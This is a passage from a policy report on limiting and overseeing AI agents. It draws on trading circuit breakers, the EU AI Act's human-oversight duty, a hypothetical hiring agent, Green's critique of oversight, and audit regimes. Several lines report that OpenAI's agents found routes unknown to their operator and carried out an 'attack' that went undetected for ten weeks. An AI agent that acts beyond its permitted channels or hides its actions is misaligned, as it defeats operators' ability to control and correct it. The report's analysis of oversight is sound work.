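The futures data can't prove that the circuit breaker caused the price swings, because bad news would both make prices swing and bring the market closer to the threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges reports that in March 2020 traders instead tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, but it represents exchanges and so has an interest in the result. Four halts in one month, three of them within six minutes of the opening, are also too few to settle the question.

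There is more agreement that a badly chosen threshold does harm. China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5 per cent threshold in January 2016 and abolished it after it halted trading on two of its first four days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that these halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. Chen, quoted by MIT Sloan, thinks a market as volatile as China's needs a wider threshold than the American one. The American breaker also developed by trial and error. Its designers tightened the thresholds after an event failed to trigger a halt, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020).

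Chen would also prefer regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on the fall in price alone. That might avoid some unnecessary halts. But disorder is harder to define than a 7 per cent fall, and the halt would come later if a person had to judge it.

### Why orders are easier to limit than an agent's actions

An order to buy or sell shares has few parts, and the important ones are numbers. A computer can multiply the quantity by the price to get the amount at stake, then add that to the total from earlier orders. A limit on the total works equally well against a typing mistake, a faulty server or a reckless trader. Knight could have protected itself without foreseeing that Power Peg would start running again, by deciding how much the firm could afford to lose and connecting that number to the system that sent the orders.

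Companies can measure some agents' work in this way. In Besanson's simulation, simple limits on purchase orders worked as reliably as a more elaborate system. Meta caps the number of changes each of its runbooks can merge in a day. A company could also cap the money an agent spends, the files it deletes or the emails it sends. These caps would stop an agent stuck in a loop, much as an automatic limit would have stopped Knight's server.

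But for many actions, the number taken is a poor measure of the harm. An agent limited to 50 emails a day can leak a client list in one of them. There is also no common unit, like the dollar in trading, for adding the risk of sending an email to the risk of deleting a folder.

Every order also has to pass through a known last point before the exchange, so a broker can put its limits there. An agent that can run code, however, may find routes that its operator doesn't know about, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

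The law also helps, because Rule 15c3-5 makes one firm responsible for the limits and gives it control of them. With an AI agent, the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent and its user may each control some of the settings. Knight's case shows that a clear legal duty doesn't guarantee working limits, but the duty did give the SEC a firm to hold responsible and a list of what that firm should have done.

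An exchange can also halt trading for everyone at once and cancel some trades afterwards. After the halts of March 2020, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through too late. Hugging Face could cut agents off from its own systems, but it could not stop them from going elsewhere, and nobody can undo the disclosure of a password.

Finally, when a control rejects an order, the worst result is usually a missed trade. One exception occurred at Citigroup in May 2018. A client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the orders would offset each other. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected, split it into two smaller orders and got the first through before the market closed. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the price,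 and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

Agents take many more actions that depend on each other in this way. An agent that hits a limit halfway through moving a customer database might leave some records in the old system and some in the new one, so whoever sets the limit also has to plan for what happens after the agent stops. A company can avoid much of this by giving an agent fewer tools. A purchasing agent that can only submit orders through one payment system is almost as easy to limit as a trading program, but it can't do most of the work companies want general agents to do.

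## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much more general than the US Market Access Rule, which requires a broker's systems to reject particular kinds of order. The Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems "effectively", without defining the word. The systems it classes as high-risk include AI used in hiring, credit decisions, policing and medical devices. EU lawmakers postponed this requirement in July 2026, days before it was due to start for most of these systems, so no company has had to comply with it yet.

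### What Article 14 requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The duty of human oversight falls mainly on the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 26 then requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

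The provider must enable those people, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

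These are all abilities, and nothing in the list obliges anyone to read every output or approve every action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, arguing that the kind of oversight a system needs depends on the provider's risk assessment. Checking afterwards may be enough if staff can undo a mistake. If they can't, and the remaining risk is unacceptable, someone has to be able to step in before the system acts.

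Remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a watch list, is an exception. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But this rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so some of the most likely users may be exempt.

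Kaptein and colleagues say that sending every agent action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. It is doubtful that this would satisfy even the letter, because the text requires effective oversight and mentions automation bias. Someone who clicks through 500 requests a day provides little oversight. However, Article 14 is about how systems are designed, so a provider that supplies a working override and clear instructions may have met its duty even if the deployer's staff never use the override.

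### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a company sells an agent that screens job applicants. The agent reads each CV and decides what to do next, which might be to look up the applicant's published work, check a qualification or hold a short chat interview. It then ranks the applicants, books interviews and drafts rejection emails.

The Act has no separate category for agents, but Nannini and colleagues say a recruiting agent is clearly high-risk because of what it does. It remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, which summarizes the Commission's draft guidelines. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't change the classification either, because the guidelines treat them as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

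Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't rely on terms of service that exclude hiring if its marketing promotes that use. An employer that adapts a general office agent to screen applicants may become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

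The Act is less clear about how much checking the employer has to do, and it gives no figure for how many applications the employer should read. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the agent rejects 950. Recruiters who read only the shortlist will never see a wrongful rejection. Reading all 950 rejected applications at ten minutes each would take 158 hours, while reading a random sample of 100 would take about 17. If 50 of the rejections were wrong, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. If ten were wrong, the chance would be about two in three. Sampling is a good way to detect a common fault, but it doesn't help the wrongly rejected applicants outside the sample.

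The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), another EU law, may require more. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The employer might therefore hold the rejection emails until a recruiter has considered them. Nannini and colleagues suggest that a system holding an action for approval should pause only the steps that depend on that action. The agent could keep booking interviews in the meantime.

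Lawyers also disagree about whether this kind of oversight can work for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14 assumes a degree of control over agents that is hard to establish. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that reacting to an agent's behaviour has limits, but argues that oversight arranged in advance can meet the requirement. For the hiring agent, that could mean deciding which tools it may use and which applicants it must refer to a recruiter.

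Rules that people write and machines apply could count as part of human oversight if a court agreed, and people would then have much less to read. Such rules probably couldn't replace human oversight, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use.

### When the agent changes after sale

Several other duties apply once a system is in use. The system must keep automatic logs, and the provider must monitor how it performs after sale. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them under the 2024 text. Unlawful discrimination by the hiring agent could count as a serious incident. But rejected applicants rarely know why they were rejected, so the provider may not learn of the discrimination unless its own monitoring detects it.

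Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" afterwards requires a new assessment. The definition has two parts:

substantial modification = not planned in the first assessment AND (affects compliance OR changes the intended purpose)

If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change, which would apply to the hiring agent as follows:

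| Change in the hiring agent | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| It chooses a different sequence of tools from the documented list | No, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented this |
| It retrains itself on recruiters' decisions | Possibly, if the first assessment didn't cover this |
| It remembers whom managers hired and gradually favours similar applicants | Unclear |

The law is therefore fairly clear that the provider of an agent that picks its own tools must assess the range of behaviour those tools allow. The provider doesn't have to predict every sequence in which the agent might use them.

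The test for software updates in the Commission's general guide to product rules depends on whether the update changed the product in a way the original risk assessment didn't anticipate, whether it increased the risk or changed the hazard, and whether someone then supplied the modified product or put it into service. This works for an update released on a particular day, but it is harder to apply to gradual change in the hiring agent, whose memory grows with every appointment without a new release.

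Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't lawfully go on the EU market if its provider can't trace this kind of drift. They call this the current legal position, but the requirements they rely on didn't yet apply to such systems when they wrote in April 2026.

They recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and reassessing the agent when its behaviour moves too far from a baseline. For the hiring agent, the provider could rerun the same 500 past applications every month and compare the rankings. The provider would still have to decide how large a difference matters, a question Kaptein and colleagues also left open for their monitor.

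### How the law itself kept pace

In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties. The main reason was that the technical standards meant to explain how to comply weren't ready. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets the benefit of a legal presumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records most of the delays:

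| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final Act |
| April and August 2025 | The standards bodies miss two deadlines |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus takes effect |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for listed uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
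| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The first standard, which covers quality management, took 41 months from the Commission's request. The standard on human oversight was still unfinished. By comparison, agents' scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, rose from under 2 per cent to over 70 per cent in about two years.

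The Commission also missed its deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, but the Commission published only a draft in May. Nannini and colleagues found no official guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. They also report that most of the draft standards were confidential, which makes it hard for companies to prepare. In November, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

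When the Commission proposed the delay, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it was "not about backing down from the rules", TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports. It makes sense not to enforce duties before companies can find out how to meet them. But the delay also affects which systems the duties will cover, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. More hiring agents can now go on sale before then. If one drifts without any change to its design, its provider could argue that it is still exempt.

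### Do general duties age better?

The Commission's consolidated text shows no Omnibus amendments to Article 14. Legislators drafted the Act before AI agents were widely used, but they didn't have to rewrite the oversight duty to cover them. The problems were with the dates and the detailed standards. This supports the view that a general duty lasts longer than a detailed rule, because companies can change how they comply as the technology changes.

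The Act's more detailed parts can also be updated. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year, and it can add a use without a whole new Act. By contrast, nobody had checked whether Citigroup's loosened trading limit was out of date.

However, Article 14 has lasted without amendment partly because nobody has had to apply it. It is also too general to give companies a test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. One employer might read 100 of the agent's 950 rejections, another might read ten, and a third might give a recruiter the list of names and an "approve all" button. The third employer's oversight is clearly inadequate, but the other two cannot tell from Article 14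 whether they have done enough.

The Market Access Rule avoids some of this uncertainty by letting each firm choose its limits but requiring a machine to enforce them. A similar approach might work for human oversight. The law could require providers to measure how many known errors overseers catch and publish the result, without setting one pass mark for every kind of system.

### Green's critique of human oversight

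In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) asks whether people can do what oversight duties require. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

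He finds problems with all three approaches. An organisation can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Regulators responded by asking for meaningful involvement, but none of the policies he examined defines it. And most of the evidence he cites suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong:

- Police in London using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate.
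- Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode advice to release defendants, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.
- Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong.
- Training reduced some aspects of automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

The last two results are directly relevant to Article 14, which relies on people interpreting output correctly and staying aware of automation bias. Experiments with approval prompts also found that people often approve what they should refuse. The evidence about judges is harder to interpret because a judge who overrides a score may know something the score leaves out, and whether more detention is harmful depends partly on the case, though that wouldn't justify the racial differences.

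Green's second objection is that human oversight makes bad systems seem acceptable and shifts the blame for their mistakes. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A recruiter who approves a hiring agent's rejections could take the blame for a ranking method that someone else designed.

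Green himself cites contrary evidence, including a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. He also cites experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. A recruiter could do this by rating a sample of applicants before looking at the agent's ranking.

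Green's evidence is also about people judging individual predictions, whereas Article 14 covers monitoring and stopping a whole system as well. Some of an agent's mistakes are easier to recognise than a bad prediction. A recruiter can see at once that an agent has emailed the wrong applicant, but may have to wait years to find out whether a risk score was right. Still, the power to stop a system helps only if people use it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped their test on 27 June, but they let it continue.

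The Act also has separate requirements for accuracy, data quality and security, and human oversight under Article 14 is meant particularly for the risks that remain after a provider has met them. This answers Green's criticism only if those other requirements work. If the hiring agent discriminates, a recruiter at the end of the process is unlikely to correct its decisions reliably.

Green would keep people involved, but he wants government agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that its overseers can do their job. Developers would test oversight first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's case.

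The experiments would help provide the test that Article 14 lacks. An employer could put 20 known errors among 200 of the agent's decisions and count how many its recruiters catch. Public approval would be harder to adapt to private employers, and requiring it for every new version could delay a useful correction.

### Approving planned changes and auditing developers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical software in advance, under a power Congress granted in 2022. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval for a significant change to a device. It can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

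The AI Act treats planned changes much as the FDA does, except that the FDA reviews the plan, whereas the provider of a hiring agent would normally assess its own. A plan for that agent might allow a new tool for checking qualifications, provided the agent made no more errors than before on 5,000 past applications. A regulator reviewing such a plan would check the conditions once instead of checking every update. But a provider can't get advance approval for a change it hasn't thought of, such as the agent gradually coming to prefer applicants who resemble past hires.

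Illinois's SB 315 instead focuses on annual audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. An auditor can examine how a company handles alerts without reading everything its agents do, so the work doesn't have to grow with the number of actions. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI had no rule for when to stop a test. But OpenAI discovered the agents' attack only ten weeks after their first message, so an auditor who visited in April would have missed the whole episode.
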